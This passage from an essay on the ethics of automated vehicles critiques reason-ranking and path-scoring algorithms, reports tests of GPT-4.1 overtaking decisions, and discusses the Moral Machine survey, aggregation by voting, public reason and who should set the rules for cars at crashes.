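The algorithm makes most sense when all the reasons belong to one person. A driver steers right to leave the motorway, and leaves the motorway to go home. If steering right no longer gets her home, she has lost her reason to do it. John's drive home, however, was never a step towards rescuing strangers. He may well have had to give up his plan for their sake, but it takes a moral argument to show this, because the distance between the two reasons does not.

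### Does distance track importance?

The algorithm in effect uses distance as a guide to importance, and it is often a poor one. A man bleeding at the roadside needs help immediately, and his need is simple, so it counts as very proximal. If a designer enters the victim's *interest*, the car drives on, because John's plan to go home is more distal. If she instead enters the *obligation* to rescue him, the car stops. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the reason in John's story in both ways, so their algorithm gives opposite results for the same wreck.

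A career goal is one of the most distal of a driver's own reasons. Suppose she is going home for an early night before work when a friend phones from hospital and asks her to come. The visit would mean less sleep, so a car that gives priority to the more distal goal would keep heading home. Hardly anyone would rank the two that way, and the driver probably wouldn't either.

Laws are even more distal. Suppose a passenger has a severe allergic reaction on an empty road, and no ambulance can reach her in time. The speed limit outranks her plan to reach the hospital, so the car may not exceed the limit by even 1 km/h. Obeying the limit is often right, but the algorithm would require it even if speeding would save her life. A designer could add a legal duty to preserve life, but that duty would be about as distal as the speed limit, and the algorithm has no rule for ties.

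The algorithm doesn't reliably put safety ahead of individual freedom, although Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say it seems to. It protected Lucy only because her plan was to get home *safely*. Another driver might plan to be home by eight and then slow down because of fog. Slowing down is the more proximal intention and conflicts with her plan, so the car would speed up again unless the designer had also entered a norm of careful driving.

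Mecacci and Santoni de Sio add that other policies might put *some* proximal reasons above distal ones. Putting all proximal reasons first would have sent Lucy into the wreck, so a designer would need a criterion other than distance to choose which ones take priority. The scale is still useful for listing the reasons and the people who hold them.

### Scoring every path

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, replaced ranking with arithmetic. Their program leaves the planning to other software, which proposes several paths, and gives each path *T* a score:

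*S*(*T*) = *B*(*w*) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *F*ᵢⱼ(*T*)

Here *i* stands for a person and *j* for one of that person's reasons. *F* measures how well the path serves that reason, from 0 to 1, averaged over the manoeuvre. The *α*s divide a person's weight among their own reasons, and the *w*s divide the total weight among the people. The balance function *B* lowers the score if the weights are very unequal.

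Suryana and colleagues tested the formula on a version of the cyclist case. The car is on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit, behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, and the oncoming lane is empty. Three people have one reason each: a policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. The planner offers four paths.

| Path | How Suryana and colleagues characterise it |
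|---|---|
| Overtake with a small gap | Puts the driver first, with limited concern for the cyclist and the policymaker |
| Overtake with a medium gap | Balances the driver and the cyclist, with moderate concern for the policymaker |
| Overtake with a large gap | Favours the cyclist and the driver, with least concern for the policymaker |
| Stay behind | Complies fully with the law but neglects the driver and the cyclist |

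The program also scored the car's behaviour while it followed the cyclist, and requested new paths when that score fell below 0.7. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. A heavy weight on the cyclist favoured overtaking with a large gap, and a heavy weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind. Near the boundaries between these results, a slight change in the weights switched the car from one path to another.

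### Why the tightest overtake won

A path with "limited concern" for two of the three people ranks first, which is odd because all three count equally. This happens mostly because of how the program models their interests.

The policymaker's score is 1 while the car is in its lane and falls as the car moves across the line. If the program measures distance in metres, a car one metre over still scores 0.82. The score therefore penalises breaking an absolute prohibition only mildly, and the tightest overtake scores highest because it strays least into the other lane. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might regard compliance as all or nothing.

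The driver's score stays at 1 until he has followed the cyclist closely for a set time. It then falls by about 18 per cent each second, reaching 0.14 after ten seconds.

The cyclist's score is a safety score multiplied by a comfort score. Within a threshold distance, the safety score falls by 18 per cent for every metre the car comes closer. Once the car has been within that distance for too long, the comfort score falls by 18 per cent for every further second. So in this model, passing a cyclist at one metre instead of two is as bad for him as following him for one more second.

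Averaging over time makes the close pass matter even less. Suppose the manoeuvre takes 20 seconds and the car is alongside the cyclist for two of them. Reducing the gap from two metres to one lowers his average score by at most 0.018. The car's speed doesn't enter the calculation, although a fast pass is more dangerous than a slow one.

The model also gives a strange result when the car stays further back, because the driver's impatience and the cyclist's discomfort both build up only while the car is close. A car that followed the cyclist from further back would score a perfect 1 for all three people, even though its driver would be moving at only 5 km/h. That path would have ranked above the other four if the planner had included it.

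Changing the weights would not remove these faults, because they are in the scoring functions. A designer could make the cyclist's score drop steeply when the vehicle passes closer than the legal distance, and make the driver's score depend on his arrival time. She could also change how the program combines the scores from different moments of a manoeuvre. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a doctoral dissertation that includes a revised version of the scoring study, notes that averaging is only one option. If the safety part depended on the most dangerous moment, a few uneventful seconds could not offset a near miss.

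### The balance function

Suryana and colleagues added the balance function so that a designer could not simply ignore somebody. It compares the chosen weights with an ideal set, normally equal weights:

*B* = (1 − *r*/*q*) × *m*

In this formula, *r* is the root-mean-square difference between the chosen and ideal weights, *q* is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, and *m* is the smallest ratio of a chosen weight to its ideal. *B* is 1 if the weights are equal and 0 if anyone has no weight.

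For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, *r* is 0.189, *q* is 0.577 and *m* is 0.6, so *B* is about 0.40. The 2025 paper gives 0.487, and Suryana repeats that figure in the dissertation. Leaving out *q* gives 0.487, so the published calculation probably omitted it.

The error doesn't affect which path the car chooses, because the balance function *B* depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. If a designer gives the driver a weight of 0.98 and the other two people 0.01 each, *B* makes all the scores tiny, but the car still chooses what suits the driver in almost every case. *B* changes the outcome only when a weight is exactly zero, because every path then scores zero.

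The function can still cause problems if the program uses a fixed threshold. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, even a perfect path scores only 0.40. If the designer kept the threshold of 0.7, no path could reach it, and the car would keep requesting alternatives. Suryana and colleagues accept that real situations often require unequal weights, for instance to give safety more importance, and say that their framework does not determine what the weights should be.

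### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the choices behind a score matter. John's car has found a wreck and can either stop or make an emergency call and drive on. Each option gets a score for the victim, the owner and a norm that requires people to help.

| Option | Victim | Owner | Norm | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
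| Call and drive on | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the car stops. If the owner's weight is *w* and the victim and the norm share the rest equally, stopping scores 1 − 0.8*w*, while calling and driving on scores 0.55 + 0.35*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.39, so the car drives on if the owner's weight rises from a third to 0.40. It would be hard to justify to the victim's family a weight of 0.40 rather than 0.35.

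Other small changes have a similar effect, even if everyone and everything on the list keeps an equal weight:

| Change to the example | Stop | Call and drive on |
|---|---|---|
| An ambulance is nearby, so the call scores 0.8 for the victim | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| John has a colleague in the car who also wants to get home | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| The designer leaves out the norm because it only expresses the victim's need | 0.60 | 0.75 |

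The ambulance ought to make a difference, because it leaves less for John to do. The other two changes are more worrying. Adding the colleague, a second person with a fairly minor interest, is enough to outweigh a victim whose condition has not changed. If the norm exists only to protect victims, the original table counted the victim's need twice, and the car stopped only because of that.

A further problem is that everyone's scores run from 0 to 1, whatever they stand to lose. The difference between 0.2 and 0.9 for the owner is about an hour of his evening, while the difference between 0.6 and 1.0 for the victim may be his life. Equal weights therefore count the owner's loss as the larger one. If a designer thinks that what the victim stands to lose matters 50 times as much, she has to give the victim about 88 times the owner's weight. The balance function would then reduce every score almost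 to zero, penalising her for accounting for the difference in stakes.

Scoring at least makes designers write down their assumptions, so that other people can criticise them. Suryana and colleagues also suggest working backwards from the path a car took to the weights that would explain it. A regulator might use this to check a car without seeing the company's source code. But if John's car stops, she learns only that the owner's weight was below 0.39, and even that requires already knowing the scores. She would need many decisions and a good model of the interests involved to work out the weights precisely.

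### Limits on what a car may trade away

The worked example left out the option of driving on without calling anyone. Suppose this option scores 1.0 for the owner and 0 for the victim and the norm. If a designer relies on weights alone, the car will choose it once the owner's weight exceeds about 0.85. If she instead requires the car to call for help whenever it has confirmed that someone is hurt, the option is ruled out whatever the weights. The car can still weigh the owner's evening against the benefit of stopping. The maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner is a limit of this kind.

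Limits also stop many small interests from adding up to override a serious one. In a weighted sum, the delays to twenty drivers queuing behind a cyclist might together outweigh his safety, but they cannot if the car may never pass him at less than a fixed distance.

Such a limit differs from giving safety strict priority, which would make the slightest gain in safety outweigh any other gain. Waiting behind a parked van is nearly always a little safer than driving round it, so under strict priority the car would wait until the van left. With a limit, the car may drive round the van as long as the risk is acceptable.

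But someone has to set the limit, and the car must then reject any path that exceeds it even slightly, however much good that path would do. If the maximum risk is 1 in a million, a risk of 1.01 in a million is too high. Several limits together may also rule out every option. In thick fog, stopping at a wreck may be too dangerous for the car's occupants, while driving on may leave a man to bleed to death. The designer then has to rank the limits, but only for cases in which the car cannot respect them all.

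In the cyclist case, the limits can matter more than the weights. A minimum passing distance would exclude the small-gap overtake, which ranked first with equal weights. If the solid line is also a limit, all three overtakes are excluded. The car then stays behind the cyclist whatever weight the driver has, and only its following distance is left to decide.

Many of the experts Suryana interviewed reasoned this way, treating safety as a condition for overtaking. According to the dissertation, they generally counted efficiency and comfort as benefits only once the manoeuvre was safe. Most of the experts who ranked the cyclist first among the three people cited his vulnerability, while those who ranked the policymaker first cited the rule of law and the need for safe, predictable traffic.

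These explanations are hard to reproduce with a fixed weight for each person, because the weight of a driver's time may range from nothing on a dangerous road to quite a lot on a clear one. Suryana writes in the dissertation's summary that human reasons do not work like fixed values or isolated cost terms. The dissertation's scoring method nevertheless gives each person a single reason and a fixed weight, and sets no minimum for the cyclist's safety.

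### Giving a model its reasons in words

A designer can also state the limits and the other reasons in ordinary language and leave the weighing to an AI model. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text and respond in text, change their driving decisions when given such reasons.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and nano. They left out newer models because of cost and limited access, so the results describe systems well behind the current ones. Each model received a simulated view from a car behind a cyclist on a road with double solid lines, along with speeds and distances, and had to choose whether to overtake or stay behind. In some runs, it also received the 13 categories of reasons from the expert interviews, written as a policy. Avoiding physical harm always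 came first, and the model had to weigh the other categories.

In the first test, the oncoming lane was empty and the car had been following for 24 seconds. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons given | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons given | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons given, and the model must think step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
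| Reasons given, and the model must compare both options | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, no model ever overtook, even when it had to think step by step or compare the options. With them, GPT-4.1 overtook every time under either of those instructions. Because the researchers kept the scene the same, this is good evidence that the text made a difference, but weaker evidence that the models responded to the reasons *as reasons*. The researchers always supplied all 13 reasons together, so we can't tell which ones mattered, and they did not compare the policy with an irrelevant text of similar length. In the abstract, they describe reasons as causally influencing decisions, but in the discussion they say they are not making causal claims with the framework.

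Suryana and colleagues counted overtaking as the correct answer, saying that a clear majority of experts recommended it, but the dissertation identifies only six of the 18 experts as saying that the car should overtake. When the researchers added an oncoming car, GPT-4.1 still chose to overtake in 93 per cent of the runs in which it compared both options at length. They described this as strong alignment with expert judgment, but the experts had judged only a scene with an empty oncoming lane.

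The 93 per cent is strange because the same model with the same instructions overtook in only 77 per cent of runs when the road was empty. Answer length also had a large effect. When the researchers asked for only a few sentences of explanation, the model overtook in 97 per cent of runs on the empty road and never with the oncoming car. These shorter answers look much more sensible, although the reasons were the same.

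The researchers then kept the oncoming car and varied five other factors, running each of the 120 possible combinations 30 times. They measured safety by the time left before a collision, from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. A statistical model fitted to the results gives the following estimates.

| Condition | Effect on the odds of overtaking | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1.7 seconds to collision, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of following, long explanation | – | 12.4% |
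| 8.5 seconds to collision | × 20.4 | 74.3% |
| A vehicle is waiting behind | × 3.8 | 34.9% |
| The passenger is in a hurry | × 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds of following | × 0.95 (not statistically significant) | 11.9% |
| Short explanation | × 0.015 | 0.2% |

GPT-4.1 responded strongly to the safety margin, as one would hope. It did not respond to how long the car had been behind the cyclist, although both the driver's delay and the cyclist's discomfort grow with time. A passenger in a hurry made it less likely to overtake, which surprised the researchers. That might be the right response, since none of the experts put the passenger's punctuality first. But the model may have become more cautious because the word "hurry" often appears in stories about accidents. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

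The length of the explanation had the largest effect, although length is not a reason for or against overtaking. With the oncoming car, the long comparisons took almost 20 seconds on average, by which time the traffic would have changed completely. The short answers took less than six seconds. When the researchers connected the model to a driving simulator, they used short answers, and the car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind when another car was coming.

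The results also suggest that a limit written in words may not reliably constrain the model. With long explanations, the model sometimes overtook and sometimes stayed behind in the same situation. If it had treated avoiding harm as a fixed condition, one would expect it to refuse every overtake below some safety margin and decide the other cases on different grounds. A designer who wants the limit to hold could put it in separate software that blocks any overtake without enough room, and let the model choose only among the remaining manoeuvres.

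## Why reasonable people disagree, and who may decide

Suppose a legislature votes on a bill to make every automated car stop at a crash, as John's did, and four members vote against it. Anna thinks false alarms would injure more people than the stops would save. Ben accepts that the bill would save lives, but he doesn't think anyone should lose control of their own car for a stranger's sake. Carla doesn't mind compulsion, but she thinks a passing driver owes a stranger only a phone call. Daniel objects that cars would have to stop even where enough people were already helping. The bill's sponsor tells him that cars should obey the law even then, because nobody can rely on a rule that every manufacturer interprets for itself.

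Anna disagrees with the sponsor about the facts about risk, Ben about the weight of liberty against safety, Carla about how far duties to strangers reach, and Daniel about the authority of law. Trial results might persuade Anna but would be irrelevant to Carla, who needs a moral argument such as the comparison with the drowning child. An override button might satisfy Ben, and Daniel would probably support the bill if it had an exception.

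### The burdens of judgement

Some of this disagreement would probably survive any amount of evidence and discussion. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio expect this in any design process, although they offer the proximity scale partly to keep designers from choosing reasons arbitrarily.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked why people who are honest, informed and willing to cooperate still reach different conclusions. He listed six causes, which he called the *burdens of judgement* and distinguished from prejudice, self-interest and error. All six affect the bill.

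| Burden | How it affects the bill |
|---|---|
| The evidence is complex and conflicting | A simulation and a road trial may give different rates of false alarms |
| People who agree on what matters may weigh it differently | Ben and the sponsor both value liberty and rescue |
| Concepts have vague edges | "Seriously hurt" clearly covers a man who is bleeding heavily, but perhaps not one who is sitting on the kerb holding his wrist |
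| Experience shapes judgement | One member once waited an hour for an ambulance, while another once lost control of a car when its software failed |
| Different kinds of moral consideration support each side | The victim's need and the occupant's authority over her own journey have no common unit |
| No set of institutions has room for every value | A law cannot guarantee that cars always stop and also leave the choice to their occupants |

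People can disagree reasonably even when one answer is better than the others. Ben and the sponsor can each think the other is mistaken, and one of them may be right. In Raz's example of choosing between law and the clarinet, by contrast, neither career is better. Some answers are unreasonable, such as a rule that cars stop only for well-dressed victims, which nobody could reach by weighing everyone's interests carefully.

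The burdens matter most when people want to enforce their conclusions. If Ben has thought as carefully as the sponsor, her confidence in her view is not enough to justify imposing it on him. She needs a justification he could also accept, or a fair way to decide despite the disagreement.

### The Moral Machine survey

One way to decide is to survey the public. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors saw a car about to kill one of two groups and chose which group it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

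Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The website also varied whether people were inside the car, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. The many combinations let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered on average. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

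The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the "Southern" one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a strong preference for sparing women and fit people. Respondents from poorer countries or countries with weaker legal institutions tended to be more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Most of these differences were in the strength of a preference rather than its direction.

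Awad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. The dilemmas also specified who would die, which no car could know. Opinions may change once real automated vehicles have killed people named in the news.

Other critics doubt that even a perfect survey would tell designers what to do. Roff argues that experiments like this show what participants think, which may differ from what morality requires. She adds that people's choices under risk are often inconsistent, which makes intuitions poor training data. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that cars designed around a region's preferences would also reflect that region's biases. For example, in countries where respondents favoured executives over homeless people, a car that followed their preferences would also favour executives.

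Later research has moved towards ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that "hitting the brakes" doesn't avoid the moral questions about how to distribute risk. They used interactive pictures of regular traffic instead of a choice between two groups of victims. This is closer to the cyclist's case, but still quite different from John's. His car hasn't hurt anyone. The question is how much of his evening it may take up to help people someone else has hurt, and knowing that most people would spare a child before an old man doesn't help answer it.

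### What public preferences can settle

Preferences alone can settle some questions. If most people find a gentle chime clearer than a spoken warning, and both work equally well, a manufacturer should use the chime. Surveys also help to predict how people will react to a rule. If 80 per cent of drivers say they would never buy a car that can lock its pedals, a government should expect that requiring this feature would slow the adoption of automated cars.

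But the 80 per cent cannot establish that an accident victim has no claim to help, just as a poll of people on a riverbank could not cancel a drowning child's claim. Awad and colleagues agree that public opinion should not automatically decide policy. Their respondents preferred to spare the young, which conflicts with the German ethics commission's rule against distinguishing between victims by age. Awad and colleagues conclude that a government may still follow the German rule, but would have to explain it and prepare for a backlash if a car killed children.

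Preferences are more useful for questions about burdens. If most people would accept a ten-minute delay to help a stranger, a legislature has some evidence that requiring one is not asking too much. It would need to ask about an actual delay in a realistic case, because people may say they would accept a longer delay than they would in practice.

### Decisions by vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned an earlier set of Moral Machine answers into a working method. Their data covered 1.3 million people and 18 million comparisons. The method has four steps:

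1. Each person compares pairs of outcomes.
2. A program infers how much weight that person gives to each feature, such as the number of victims.
3. The program averages everyone's weights into one set.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores its options with the average weights and picks the highest.

The averaging happens in advance because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions about how preferences vary, the highest-scoring option would be a winner under many common voting rules, so a designer wouldn't have to choose between those rules. Noothigattu and colleagues would use the method only when the car has no technical way of avoiding the dilemma and the law doesn't determine what it should do. German law would probably settle John's case without a vote. In South Dakota, voters could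 compare stopping with driving on for different injuries and delays.

One argument for such methods is that individuals' random mistakes may cancel out. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for ways of combining opinions that approximate ethical truth. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a question with a correct answer, and each has a 55 per cent chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9 per cent of the time. Voting therefore magnifies errors that voters share, and the errors of the Portland drivers who made Black pedestrians wait longer did not seem random.

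Averaging also disadvantages minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups, each with a single set of preferences. Ideally, a group with 30 per cent of the population would get its way in about 30 per cent of disputes. In their model, its share falls as the groups disagree about more cases. It wins about 26 per cent of disputes if they disagree about half of all possible cases, but only about 13 per cent if they disagree about five-sixths.

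The result is worse if people can misreport their preferences, because the majority can exaggerate its view until the average matches what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues found that a stable outcome does not always exist, but when one does, the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues also discuss picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. A 30 per cent minority would then get its way 30 per cent of the time, and nobody could gain by lying about their preferences. But if the car picked a new person for each crash, it might stop for one victim and drive past another with the same injuries, and a lottery would not satisfy either family as an explanation. They conclude that disadvantaged groups need a real say in deliberation, in addition to having their answers counted.

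### Public reason

Some driving decisions that seem private when one person makes them become public questions when a company makes them for a whole fleet. In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, Himmelreich (2020) gives the example of turning left across oncoming traffic. The risk of a single turn is negligible, but, as with crossing solid lines, small risks add up over a large fleet. Himmelreich argues that everyday questions like this concern everyone in a city, so the city has to agree on an answer. The same is true of driving past wrecks, because a company that programs its cars to do this leaves someone without help at every wreck they pass, rather than at just one.

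In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021), Brändle and Schmidt try to explain what kind of agreement would be good enough. They start from a dispute between Himmelreich and Geoff Keeling. Himmelreich wrote in 2018 that the problem is primarily political and that society needs a compromise, and Keeling replied that a collective decision can be immoral. Brändle and Schmidt think both have a point. In their view, a society should not settle for whatever is popular, but it also should not impose one moral theory on citizens who reasonably reject it.

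One proposed solution is Rawls's idea of *public reason*, which requires important laws to have a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. It relies on an *overlapping consensus*, the commitments that people with different religions and philosophies share, each for their own reasons. Researchers would first have to find out what these commitments are and look for conflicts among them. They would then treat every commitment as open to revision and choose the most plausible overall set.

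When arguing about John's car, a Christian might cite the Good Samaritan, and a utilitarian might cite the number of lives saved. If Ben rejects the doctrine behind either argument, that argument gives him no reason to accept the bill. But all three probably accept a right to life and a right to travel freely. An automatic emergency call protects life and hardly limits travel, so it should pass the test easily. Locking John's pedals brings the two rights into conflict, and people who accept both may rank them differently.

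Brändle and Schmidt treat existing law as one source of shared principles. Germany's general duty to assist suggests that Germans broadly accept some compulsion to help strangers. The duty is weaker evidence that they would accept a locked steering wheel, since punishing someone afterwards for not helping differs from forcing them to help.

Brändle and Schmidt offer two main arguments for public reason. First, citizens who accept a law's justification have no reason to overturn it when power changes hands, so the law should last longer than a bargain between parties. Second, people govern themselves only if they can see the law as one they might have chosen. Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, argues that in realistic circumstances autonomy will often count against public reason. This might happen if most citizens want to argue from their religious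 or philosophical convictions, since respecting their autonomy may then mean letting them.

If the shared commitments settle too little, Brändle and Schmidt suggest that, as a stopgap, a majority apply roughly the existing rules for human drivers to automated cars. They find this unsatisfying because traffic law contains vague terms that are hard to program, and because cars might be able to follow better rules than people can. It also works badly for rescue, because a law that obliges anyone who knows of a victim to help does very little if nobody in the car is looking.

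### Who should decide?

Owner choice is a better way to add to a minimum duty than to set one. Letting owners decide would allow each to act on their own convictions without the need for agreement. Ben's car could drive on, and a nurse's could offer to stop at every crash. But the victim has no say in the settings of the cars that pass him, and the owners least willing to help would be the first to switch the feature off.

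If the law doesn't settle how a car should behave, somebody at the manufacturer will decide. *How Driverless Cars Think*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that when everyone else is speeding, driving as safely as possible may involve breaking the law, so the developer has to choose whether safety or obeying the law comes first. Manufacturers know best what their cars can detect, and they can correct a mistake quickly. But their money comes from customers rather than accident victims, so a company deciding about John's car has a motive to choose whatever annoys John least. The article calls for public debate about what developers must disclose, and disclosure would at least let outsiders see the choice.

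Legislators can bind every manufacturer at once, and they can be voted out. Brändle and Schmidt argue that a liberal democracy has to regulate automated cars because they put people's lives and bodily integrity at risk. But legislatures are slow, and statutes are often too general to program. A law can require cars to stop for "serious injury", but a detector needs a threshold for what counts as serious. Legislatures can also easily make drafting errors, such as the wrong cross-reference that left a gap in Utah's law over accidents with injuries.

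Expert bodies could test detectors and estimate the rate of false alarms above which compulsory stops would injure more people than they saved. But test results can't determine whether John may be forced to stop when false alarms are below that rate. The 18 experts interviewed about the cyclist disagreed on whether the passenger or the policymaker should take priority. Awad and colleagues add that agreement among ethicists would achieve little if citizens rejected the result and refused to use the cars.

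A referendum gives every citizen an equal say, including people who never ride in a car. But it only allows a yes or no answer, so Anna, Ben, Carla and Daniel would all vote against John's car without anyone learning that three of them might accept an emergency call. Open consultations, such as the one Britain held in 2026 on its draft safety principles, collect reasons as well as votes. However, respondents are self-selected and often represent organisations with something to gain or lose.

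A citizen panel brings together people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and question witnesses before making a recommendation. Ireland used a panel of 99 citizens and a judge to examine its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects, and voters approved a change in 2018. A panel on John's car could hear from paramedics, engineers and people whom a passing driver had rescued or ignored. But a panel this small can miss minorities. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the population, a random panel of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of including none of its members, although organisers can reserve places for them. The organisers also choose the witnesses, which can influence the result. And since nobody elected the panel, it should advise the legislature, which should make the decision.

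No candidate is well placed to decide everything about John's car, but the decision can be divided.

| Question | Who is best placed to answer it |
|---|---|
| How often does the car mistake a tow truck for a crash? | Independent experts with access to the manufacturer's data |
| Must every car report a confirmed injury? | The legislature |
| May a car lock its occupant's controls? | The legislature, after hearing from a citizen panel |
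| How should the car word its offer to stop? | The manufacturer, after testing it on users |
| Should it offer to stop when others are already helping? | The owner |

### Different countries and changes of mind

Countries can reasonably have different rules where their road customs differ or where the burdens of judgement leave several defensible answers. One country might require cars to offer to stop, and another might require only a call. But the Moral Machine's clusters are a poor reason for countries to differ on whose life counts. If people in one country care less about the old or the poor, an old or poor person there needs help just as much.

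A car that crosses a border has to follow the law on the other side. On a trip from the Netherlands to Germany, for example, the occupant's legal duty to help becomes broader. The car's software can use a map to switch rules, but the car should tell the occupant if its behavior will change. A shared international rule would be better for reporting injuries, since there is little reason for the call to depend on which side of the border the injured person is on.

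Equipment is harder to change than software. If one country required cars to be able to lock their pedals and its neighbour banned any car that could, no car could lawfully drive in both. Brändle and Schmidt warn that different interpretations of basic rights could produce such incompatible requirements for imports and exports. Governments could avoid the worst conflicts by regulating when a car may use a function instead of banning the equipment.

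Any choice should also be open to revision, because the evidence and people's commitments will change. A software update can change a whole fleet overnight, which makes mistakes easier to correct but also lets a company quietly weaken a rule. A legislature could require manufacturers to publish every change to how their cars behave in crashes, and set a date for reviewing its own law.

The review would need data from many companies. Suppose that each year one car in 1,000 comes upon a serious crash where nobody is helping. A company with 5,000 cars would have about five cases a year, too few to compare designs. Pooled data from two million cars would include about 2,000.

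The order in which a country tries the designs affects what it can learn. If cars first call for help and offer to stop, officials can count how many occupants accept and track what happens to victims when occupants refuse. The legislature could then judge whether compulsion would add much. If cars lock the pedals from the start, nobody will find out how many occupants would have stopped voluntarily.
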